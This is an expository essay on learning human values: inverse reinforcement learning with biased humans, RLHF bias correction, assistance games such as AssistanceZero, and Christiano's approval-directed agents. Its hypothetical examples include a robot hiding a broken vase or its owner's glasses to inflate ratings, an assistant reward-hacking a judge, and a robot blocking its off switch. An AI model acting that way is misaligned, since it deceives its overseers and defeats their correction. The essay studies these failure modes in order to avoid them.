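Some people foresee that they will give in to temptation and others don't. In the paper's main example, a person is walking through a small town to a vegetarian cafe, and the shortest route passes a donut shop. A "naive" walker takes that route, gives in and eats donuts. A "sophisticated" walker takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A program that accounts for both types can learn something from the detour, which would make no sense if the walker only wanted the nearest food.

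Evans and colleagues then showed their program three trips, two ending at a donut shop and one at the cafe. It gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe. A program that didn't account for temptation inferred that the walker preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this doesn't establish a majority, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits.

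In another test, 120 people who already knew that the walker had accurate information and usually liked the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation. People without this background more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer shop, and the program also ranked those explanations highly. But agreement with human judges shows only that the program's inferences about people resemble those other people make. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard, since nobody had checked the judges' answers against anyone's actual values.

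### When the model of the person is wrong

In their 2017 essay *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*, Steinhardt and Evans still considered IRL promising, but warned that a robot can infer badly wrong values if its model of the person is wrong, for instance because it leaves out such things.

The robot may be wrong about what the person knows. Someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed may seem to enjoy the walk, and someone who keeps forgetting a password may seem to like resetting it. The robot may also be wrong about what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it isn't clear that the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, and a program that learns from video needs an assumption about whether reflexes count as actions before it starts.

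Procrastination is their most detailed case. Suppose filing a tax return takes the owner 1 point of effort on the day she does it and brings her 2.5 points the day after. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, filing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 points to her, and filing tomorrow looks worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. So she waits, and makes the same calculation the next day. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and filing is still worth 0.25 points, so she files. A fully rational person would have filed on the first day or never.

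Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar person, Alice, who finishes a task on the last of nine days. After six days, a program that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to the conclusion that the task was worth less to Alice than the effort. When she did it, the program attributed everything to noise and returned roughly to its original estimate. A program that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

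A wrong model can even predict better than a nearly right one. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model based on the assumption that she enjoys boring work will predict 99 days correctly, while one that includes her real goal but gets two of the days wrong will predict only 98. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first model will wrongly predict that she ignores it. Long-term data about one person would help, but companies mostly have short records of many people, or records only of what they do online.

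Better predictions would not solve the whole problem. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that always worked, perhaps because he expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of situations. People may still judge, from their experience of addiction, that he is addicted and doesn't value smoking. The essay mentions a possible solution that Christiano, among others, has proposed, which is to rely on the choices people make after enough reflection.

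### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The biscuits raise the same difficulty as Bob's cigarettes. Suppose the owner feels no temptation but has different tastes at different times. She values biscuits 2 points more than fruit in the evening, and fruit 1 point more than biscuits when she writes a shopping list. With β = 1, she will take biscuits on 88% of evenings and put fruit on 73% of lists. The figures are the same for an owner who values fruit more but gives in to temptation. The robot can't tell these two cases apart however many evenings and lists it observes, yet it has a reason to hide the tin only if the owner is giving in to temptation.

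Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. If π is her actual policy, the robot has to find a pair with

p(R) = π

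The theorem assumes that the robot already knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so it would learn nothing from further observation. But the robot may assume nothing about the planner, which can be any function from reward functions to policies. Every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because for any policy π, some planner produces π regardless of the reward. So whatever the robot does, it cannot rule out a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake.

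The natural response is Occam's razor: prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. This depends on the programming language, so they assume a "reasonable" one, in which basic operations such as changing a sign take little code. They then give three absurd accounts of any person:

- she values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway
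- she values doing exactly what she does, and always does what she values most
- she hates doing exactly what she does, and always does what she hates most

Any correct pair must contain enough information to reproduce her whole policy. These three contain little else, so they are all close to the shortest possible length. If describing her policy takes a million bits, each pair might add a few hundred.

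They also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives a pair of nearly the same length that predicts the same behaviour. In the noisy-choice model, this means reversing the signs of β and all the rewards, which leaves their product unchanged. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who pursues what she values from someone who consistently pursues the opposite.

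Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account a sensible observer would give is considerably longer than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases are intricate, that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe despite long effort. These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive, because a human brain is complicated too, and the shortest description of what it does might contain something like values and biases. Even then, the proof about reversed signs would still hold.

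The robot might learn more by observing the person's thinking. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want to win and have worked out that her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. Observing that reasoning would reveal her goal only if the robot knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

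### How much a robot has to assume

People judge one another's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions. They hoped that a few such assumptions would be enough. For example, assuming that people usually do more of what they value rules out the reversed signs. But the robot still needs to know something about biscuits to distinguish temptation from changing tastes.

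Steinhardt had asked for guarantees that hold under well-understood assumptions, and later papers differ on how accurate those assumptions must be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a tiny bias designed by an adversary can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that even very mild errors in the human model, for example in the assumed discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the reward function. The results are compatible because the 2022 guarantee depends on extra conditions, and large errors are still possible when those conditions don't hold. It is not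 yet known which conditions real people meet.

People's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they don't know all the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies such choices between two options. Suppose the owner pours milk away whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has gone off. At 10%, the two mistakes have equal expected harm, so drinking sour milk must be nine times as bad for her as wasting good milk. If the milk were always obviously fresh or obviously sour, the robot could not learn this ratio. The paper proves that choices made under uncertainty can identify exact preferences even if the person does not decide optimally.

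Mistakes can also be informative if the robot understands them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever she values, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the reward she likes best. The robot can therefore infer what the person wants from her route only if she is an optimist.

If a program could learn people's biases from data, nobody would have to describe them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this by training a neural network to imitate the way a person plans. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong biases, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of flexibility. They recommended combining data with what is known about human biases.

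Very weak assumptions about people don't seem to be enough to learn their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what is best for her. If we assume only that she does about as well in the long run as if she had known this from the start, she could soon settle on her favourite snack and never show how she would rank the others. The noisy-choice model does give a guarantee, because under it she tries every option now and then. But to follow it perfectly, she would have to know the exact value of each option, which is an odd thing to assume about a learner.

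### Human error in the training of language models

Ordinary RLHF now uses the noisy-choice model to link raters' choices to the rewards that would explain them. For two options, this is called the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways people violate it. They sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. They also differ from one another. If 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, the comparisons look the same as if everyone slightly preferred short answers and often made mistakes. Telling these cases apart requires rankings of three or more answers.

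*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) deals with errors that most raters share. The researchers used questions that people predictably get wrong. In a famous one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be correct because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

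No fixed β can correct this. To explain a 75% preference, the biased answer must score 1.1 points more than the correct one if β is 1, and 11 points more if β is 0.1. It wins in both cases. Horter and colleagues therefore gave each comparison its own β, using a language model to estimate the probability D that the rater's choice reflected a bias:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a comparison starts to lose influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02 and one with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98, so one trustworthy choice outweighs three suspicious ones.

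On the larger of two test sets, a model trained this way gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. The gain depended on how accurately the judge, a language model, detected each bias. It was over 80 percentage points for biases detected with more than 85% accuracy, and at most one point for those detected with less than 55% accuracy. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct a judge that had mistaken the biased answer for the unbiased one.

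This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the judge and the labelled examples supply the normative assumptions that the raters' choices lack. The method works well on the Linda problem, where logic determines the right answer, but logic can't settle most value judgements. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. Armstrong and Mindermann had already warned that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her.

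The information about people in language models can also help with the inference itself. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that two answers may differ in thousands of ways, so a rater's choice alone rarely shows which difference mattered, but a language model can usually suggest a reasonable explanation in words. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses restaurant choices much like those in the 2015 paper. A language model proposes what the diner might prefer and how someone with those preferences would act, so researchers don't have to write every hypothesis by hand. The system then updates its estimates after each move.

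However, the knowledge may include a mistaken view of people. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted that people would act much more like someone who always picks the option with the highest average payoff than they really do. Such a person would turn down a certain $50 for a 50% chance of $110. If an owner takes the $50, an assistant with this view of people may conclude that she has little use for more money, when she only dislikes the risk. Newer models may predict people better, but a developer who uses one to judge human mistakes would need to check that first.

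## Whether assistance games can train real assistants

Correcting for raters' biases can make RLHF more accurate, but an assistant trained this way still aims for good ratings. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on what the user really wants, which it cannot observe. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this would give the assistant more reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive.

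### Ratings and hidden goals

Suppose the household robot breaks the vase while its owner is out. She would rate the room 8 out of 10 if the robot hid the pieces under the sofa, but only 2 if she saw them. A robot trained on her ratings gains six points by hiding the pieces. In an assistance game, the robot loses 50 points for the broken vase wherever the pieces are, so it gains nothing by hiding them.

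Suppose she asks for soup, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants tomato and a 40% chance that she wants leek. The right soup is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one nothing, and having to answer a question takes away 1 point. Guessing tomato yields 6 points on average, while asking first yields 9. But RLHF for language models usually compares single replies. If raters give a question only 4 points because it comes without soup, the robot will learn to guess.

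Calculating the reward in an assistance game requires knowing the hidden goal. Developers know it during training because they can choose a goal and give it to a simulated user. Once the assistant works for real people, nobody can score it this way, so it has to apply what it learned in training. The protection against deception also depends on what the training goals cover. If they cover soup and clean floors but not vases, a robot assistant can break a vase and hide it without losing any reward.

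### Learning and acting in a single plan

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared two ways for a robot to help people in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah later explained the results on the podcast TalkRL. In reward learning, one module estimates how likely each possible reward function is, and another acts to maximise the expected reward. In assistance, a single policy does both. Asking a question counts as an action, and each action may depend on everything the robot has seen so far.

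In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose it is five o'clock and she gets home at six. The crust takes 40 minutes, and filling and baking take another hour. The right pie is worth 100 points, a wrong one nothing, and every minute she waits after six costs half a point.

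| Plan | Pie ready at | Chance of the right pie | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and start baking | 6:40 | 33% | 13 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start | 7:40 | 100% | 50 |
| Make the crust, ask her at six, then fill it | 7:00 | 100% | 70 |

The best plan depends on an answer the robot doesn't have yet, so a robot that has to finish learning before it acts cannot make this plan. Alternating between short periods of learning and acting doesn't solve the problem, because the acting module still cannot plan around an answer the learning module will get later.

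Assistance also helps the robot choose its questions. A robot that only wants to learn its owner's reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint the house and where she would hide from Martians, because all of these questions are about her preferences. A robot that plans its actions at the same time can put off a question until the answer is likely to affect what it does. It can also help with a task while it is still learning what the task is, such as by fetching a mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie.

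These advantages disappear if all the communication takes place before the robot starts to act. Shah and colleagues proved that assistance is then equivalent to reward learning.

However, the comparison isn't directly with RLHF. Shah points out that RLHF is a way of training a system, while assistance describes what the trained system does. Developers could use human feedback to train a system that plans like the pie robot, if raters rewarded that kind of planning. The paper also considers only perfect planners and leaves open how to build one.

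### Two obstacles

Building an assistant with an assistance game is hard because the robot has to plan under uncertainty. To find the best plan, it must update the probability of every possible goal whenever the human acts, and consider how each of its actions might affect what it learns later. The algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid checking every pair of policies, but their running time still grows with the number of goals, so they are impractical when there are too many possible goals to list.

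The other obstacle is that training requires a model of the human. Go and chess programs don't need one because they improve by playing against copies of themselves. Training tends to remove any weakness in a program's play because its copy can exploit that weakness to win. Shah explained on TalkRL why this doesn't carry over to games in which both players want the same thing. Two copies of a robot might learn always to pass each other on the left in the hallway. They would never collide, so training would have nothing to correct, but the robot would still walk into an owner who keeps right.

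An assistant with a poor model of the human can be worse than no assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes simulations of people who are still learning which of several options is best for them. An assistant with the right model of how they learn improved their results. One that assumed they already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than if they had chosen alone. For example, if a robot's owner has tried green tea three times and black tea once, a robot that makes this assumption may keep serving green tea, even though she has barely started to compare them.

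### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tackled both obstacles in a game based on Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is either empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The human sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only what is already there and what the human does. The houses come from a collection people built in an earlier study, and the researchers set some of them aside for testing.

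There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Some help, such as digging out a foundation once the human has outlined it, requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding decorations requires much more. Both players receive 1 point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 point for a mistake.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard RL algorithm. It easily learned to build houses when it could see the goal, but when the goal was hidden it learned to do almost nothing. If the assistant has a probability p of being right about a block, placing the block is worth

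p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points on average, so it should build only if it is right more than half the time. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, and the clearest lesson it can learn at first is to stop building. The signal is also noisy. Its reward depends partly on the human's moves, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

The best of about 20 versions of PPO built 7% of the house. It rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which made the signal less noisy. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward if it prevented the human from acting and did the work itself. The shared reward in an assistance game removes that incentive, but it made learning harder here.

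### How AssistanceZero works

The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, predicts the goal separately from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that chooses moves in Go and chess by simulating many possible continuations. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules, including what counts as a win. Simulating the building game also requires predicting whether a block belongs to the house and what the human will do next.

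AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. The network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the future reward
- a probability for each kind of block at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human could take next

The search uses the predictions about blocks and human actions to simulate what might happen. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a position should hold stone, 20% that it should hold glass and 10% that it should stay empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, and placing glass is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Each block counts separately, so 11,000 such probabilities, ten for each of the 1,100 positions, are enough to calculate the expected reward of a move without listing the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

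The two kinds of learning also use different evidence. After a practice game, the training program can compare the network's predictions with the real house, position by position, which is much more informative than a noisy score. The network also learns to choose the actions the search recommends. It learned this so well that switching off the search after training made no difference.

With the same simulated human, the assistant now built 27% of the house, and the human needed 158 actions instead of 200. Training PPO to predict the goal as an extra task had not helped, which suggests that the improvement came from planning with the predictions as well as from making them. AssistanceZero also needed memory, since a version that could not remember earlier moves made the house slightly worse on average.

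### Finding a realistic partner

For the human model, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human expert as the assistant. They built eight simulated humans from these recordings, from RL or from both, and compared how much of a house each could finish alone:

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans simulated with RL | 96% and 97% | 100% |
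| Imitation of the recorded people | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The RL models built far too quickly and predicted people's actions badly. One of them approximated the noisy-choice model that much IRL research relies on. The imitation model predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. A model that combined imitation with search built at a realistic speed and still predicted people's actions fairly well.

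When the researchers tested each assistant with all eight simulated humans, the assistants trained with the two RL models did worst. The researchers chose the combined model for the main comparison.

### How much it helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict what a human would do next, much as a code-completion program does. The other had further training on recordings of the expert assistant. This further training corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF in which a language model learns to imitate good answers.

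| Assistant | House completed by both | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction of human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction plus imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about 27% of the work, while the other two saved 2%.

After a practice round, sixteen people then each built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated an expert, and with a real expert who couldn't see the goal. Nobody knew which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way AssistanceZero responded to corrections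 impressed several participants. If it had built the walls too high and a participant removed one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant when there are too many goals to list. But the study covers only one kind of task, and a blueprint is an unusually clear goal. A program can check every block, and the participants could not change their minds about what they wanted.

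The imitating assistant also learned from only nine recorded sessions of an expert helping someone, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation and learn the correct answer after each game. The researchers put effort into tuning the imitating assistant, trying 540 combinations of training settings, but the result is weak evidence about how well imitation would work for a company with millions of examples.

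The study did not test full RLHF, because most of the assistant's actions are movements and a rater could hardly say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. It therefore cannot show that assistance games work better than RLHF. It also didn't test whether assistance games reduce deception, since the participants could see every block the assistant placed.

### From blocks to conversations

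Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how to train a language model in this way. Messages would replace actions. The developers would write descriptions of many tasks, and one language model would play a user who wants help with one of them. The assistant would see the user's messages but not the description. After the conversation, another model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. An assistant that left a bug in the code would lose reward even if the user hadn't noticed it.

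Using a judge brings back part of the problem with ratings. The judge is given the user's goal, which a human rater may have to guess, but it can still rate a bad answer as good. An assistant trained against it could learn to exploit those mistakes, which would be reward hacking. Hidden tests are harder to exploit, but most requests don't come with tests. The simulated user also has to behave like a real one, and language models can be inaccurate about how people behave.

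The closest attempt so far uses prompts instead of training the assistant. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to goals that users express in words and change as they talk. For example, a user might start with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later rule out dairy. The original CIRL game cannot represent this because it has a single fixed goal, taken from a list the designer must write in advance.

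Their system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals that fit the conversation and to remove sets that no longer fit. In one version, the model also compares the sets in pairs and picks the more likely one. A clear win adds two points to the winner's wins and two to the loser's losses, so a set with three clear wins and one clear loss has an estimated probability of 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 75%. The assistant acts on sets that score high enough and can ask about the others.

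Ma and colleagues tested the system on 30 multiple-choice questions, with each possible answer written as a goal. When the right goal was among the 20 candidates, comparing pairs of candidates found it every time, while asking the model for the most likely goal worked in about 60% of cases. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, both methods were right only about a third of the time. Careful reasoning about probabilities could not help when the right goal was missing, just as the robot that considered only waste and tax records could never recognise love letters.

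In simulated shopping, household and programming tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that read only the conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more to run. Language models gave most of the scores, and human raters ranked the methods similarly in a small check on shopping and household tasks. GOOD also scored much higher on whether its actions could be traced to its goals, but the other assistants were bound to score badly because they didn't list goals.

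Dragan, who co-wrote the AssistanceZero paper, also belongs to a team that has tried to train assistants without inferring goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues say that assistants trained on an inferred reward often finish tasks by themselves when they should leave important decisions to the user. The team instead trained a programming assistant to increase its user's empowerment, meaning the ability to bring about the changes the user wants. Such an assistant might write the routine part of a program and stop where the user has to choose between two designs. The training needed only existing text, not human ratings.

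In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an overview of research in the field, lists it with AssistanceZero. However, the assistant omits the belief about the user's goal, which is central to CIRL and to the off-switch argument.

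### CHAI's influence on deployed assistants

CIRL clearly influenced this research. AssistanceZero uses CIRL's two players, shared reward and hidden goal, and GOOD explicitly modifies the CIRL game. There is much less evidence that CIRL shaped the assistants that companies sell.

The strongest evidence against that claim comes from researchers who would like it to be true. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell and Dragan, called assistance games a poorly studied way to train assistants and described RLHF and its variants as part of the dominant approach. Ma and colleagues, who include CIRL's lead author, wrote that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. That statement appears in a revised version of their paper that cites work from 2026. Both groups had good reason to mention a commercial system built on assistance games if they knew of one.

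A company can get an assistant to ask which soup its user wants by telling raters to reward useful questions. The assistant's resemblance to the robot in an assistance game is therefore weak evidence of where the idea came from.

CIRL may have had more influence on how researchers think about assistants than on how they train them. In 2021 Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether assistance games were mainly a method of analysis for noticing problems in how people specify goals, and Hadfield-Menell agreed. Such influence is hard to trace, because a researcher can use the framework to find a flaw in a system and then fix it with ordinary training.

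Several former CHAI members now work at large AI companies. One of them, Shah, said on TalkRL that he would keep arguing at DeepMind for systems that learn and act in a single plan, though he didn't expect to do more research on the mathematics himself. His statement doesn't show that DeepMind trained an assistant that way.

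## How an approval-directed agent chooses

Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, which he shared on the forum LessWrong on 12 December 2014, proposes an agent called Arthur with an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur doesn't pursue a goal, whereas a robot in an assistance game has to work out what a person wants and then pursue it.

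### One rating instead of a sum

Let Vₜ(a) be the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give to action a at time t after long consideration. Arthur picks the action with the highest value of

E[Vₜ(a)]

A goal-directed agent trained with RL picks the action with the highest value of

E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward now and the other terms are later rewards. What this agent does now can affect every term, so it has a reason to do things that only pay off later. Arthur's rule has a single term, and later ratings do not appear in it.

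Suppose Arthur is Hugh's household robot. A second robot receives Hugh's ratings as rewards and maximises their total over this minute and the next ten, without discounting.

| Action | Rating now | Rating in each of the next ten minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put away a toy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| Stand still | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Hide Hugh's glasses | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

Without his glasses, Hugh can't see the dust and will rate everything more generously. The second robot therefore hides the glasses. Arthur compares only the ratings in the first column, so it puts away the toy.

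Arthur can still prepare for the future, because Hugh can think ahead when he rates an action. If guests are coming at six and the robot's battery is low, Hugh would rate going to the charger above putting away a toy. But Arthur will choose an action with a distant benefit only if it looks good to Hugh now.

Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, since Arthur only predicts what rating he would give. In the post on Arbital, Christiano imagines Hugh relaxing on the beach while many such agents work for him. The hypothetical Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can also spend hours on a decision that the real Hugh would make in a second, and can have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

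### What Hugh knows when he rates

To build Arthur, a programmer would have to define Hugh's approval. This would be easiest with a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. The programmer could ask what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to rate the action. Changing the name in the question would substitute a better overseer. If the system could handle only precise mathematical statements, the programmer would need a mathematical definition of approval. Christiano had worked on one but was hesitant about it.

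A third possibility is to learn approval from examples. Arthur acts on its current prediction of Hugh's approval, and Hugh can rate any action at any time, including actions Arthur didn't take. In 2014 Christiano wouldn't have used this version where the stakes were high. In later notes, however, he expected to work with systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and he considered learning from examples the closest match to such systems.

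Giving Hugh more time to think is not always better. Christiano worried that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he lives in a simulation. A few hours at his desk under normal conditions are less likely to have these effects, and his answer afterward is also easier to predict.

Arthur's choice also depends on the scale of Hugh's ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is driving towards a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could prevent this by giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe.

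Hugh could also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a collapse is 200 times as bad as a detour, he could give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse. The expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, but the detour now has the higher rating. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both.

About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano argued that Hugh needs to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. For example, suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and its evidence gives box A a 70% chance of being the right one. If Hugh knew where the diamond was, the AI's best guess would still be that he would approve of A. If he had only the AI's evidence, he would also choose A. But if the AI had seen an X-ray of the boxes and Hugh hadn't, Hugh might prefer B, and the AI would then choose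 B.

Christiano's main reason for rating actions instead of outcomes is that actions are easier to judge. To judge a whole future, which may last billions of years, Hugh might have to become much wiser and settle what kind of society he wants. He can judge a single action if he knows what the AI knows. In practice, people could judge actions with help from AI systems and use their judgements as training data. Christiano left open whether such help would let them understand everything the AI understands.

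### No final goal

A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal might never correct it. Its designers may also have to commit to starting probabilities, a theory of rational choice and a way of handling infinite quantities, and the AI may be unable to fix a bad choice. Much of MIRI's agenda dealt with such questions.

Christiano hoped to avoid most of these commitments. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of in that situation, so nobody has to decide in advance. Arthur can change its own way of reasoning, or its overseer, if Hugh approves of the change. It remains approval-directed only as long as Hugh wants it to.

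The love letters example from the off-switch game shows how this might help. The robot in that example didn't recognise the letters and dismissed its owner's attempt to stop it. Arthur might also misjudge the letters and start throwing them away, but it doesn't have to know what they are to predict that Hugh would object to a robot that blocks its off switch. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano says that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of an AI killing its user. He used the term "act-based" for agents that rely on people's short-term preferences, whether they predict approval, imitate people or infer what people want done next.

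### Small errors and large ones

Christiano also expected most errors in the design to make Arthur less useful without making it hostile. If Hugh didn't care enough to think about his ratings, Arthur would do its work half-heartedly, and somebody would soon notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because its users would change the goal if they found out.

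However, Arthur also looks for the highest number, so it could go wrong in the same way as the robot that searched a million plans and flooded the house. Arthur is safer if it compares only a few small movements at a time. If it wrongly predicts that Hugh would approve of throwing a sock in the bin, the sock is lost, and Arthur then makes a new prediction of how he would rate the next movement.

Suppose flooding the house takes three movements, and Arthur has a 1% chance of misjudging each. If these errors are independent, the chance that he makes all three is one in a million. But they may not be independent, because Hugh may approve of all three movements if he doesn't understand plumbing. A single powerful action, such as sending a bank transfer, can also do great harm.

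### Accepting correction

In the off-switch game, a robot that is confident enough stops deferring to an owner who makes mistakes. Arthur's confidence doesn't matter in the same way. If Hugh would rate asking at 0.9 and throwing some papers away without asking at 0.2, Arthur asks, however sure it is that the papers are waste and however often Hugh errs.

The same applies to an order to shut down. Arthur may believe it could serve Hugh better by staying on, but it will shut down if Hugh would approve of that. Hugh might make an exception in an emergency if he thought Arthur had good enough information to justify it. Christiano regards this as the intended behaviour.

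He also recommends that Hugh sometimes require Arthur to consult him in high-stakes situations, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Otherwise Arthur would ask only when it noticed it was unsure, and the dangerous cases are those in which it is wrongly confident.

This makes deference much easier to specify than in CIRL, but it relies heavily on Hugh and on Arthur's predictions of him. Christiano acknowledged that the approach reveals little about how a system should recognise flaws in its own reasoning. It also doesn't protect against a programming error that makes Arthur predict the wrong ratings, much as a misplaced plus sign made the robot in Carey's example fail.

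### Approval for each step of thought

Arthur may still have internal goals. To predict Hugh's ratings, it has to decide which calculations to do, and it might choose them to make the prediction accurate. It might also find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them.

Christiano's answer was to let approval govern the internal decisions as well. Suppose Arthur could next work out either which toys are blocking the door or which description of its work would make Hugh overlook the broken vase. Hugh would approve of the first calculation but not the second, so Arthur never looks for the misleading description. An agent that only maximised the final rating would have a reason to look for it.

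The follow-up states the choice more formally. The agent can make every internal decision in whatever way leads to the highest V for the final action, or each internal decision i can have its own approval function Vᵢ. Christiano preferred the second where feasible, though he didn't think the first would be disastrous.

An approval-directed program can't check whether Hugh approves each time it moves a number from one part of its memory to another, because the check would itself require moving numbers. At that level it follows instructions that a programmer has written or training has produced. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs also depend on such instructions.

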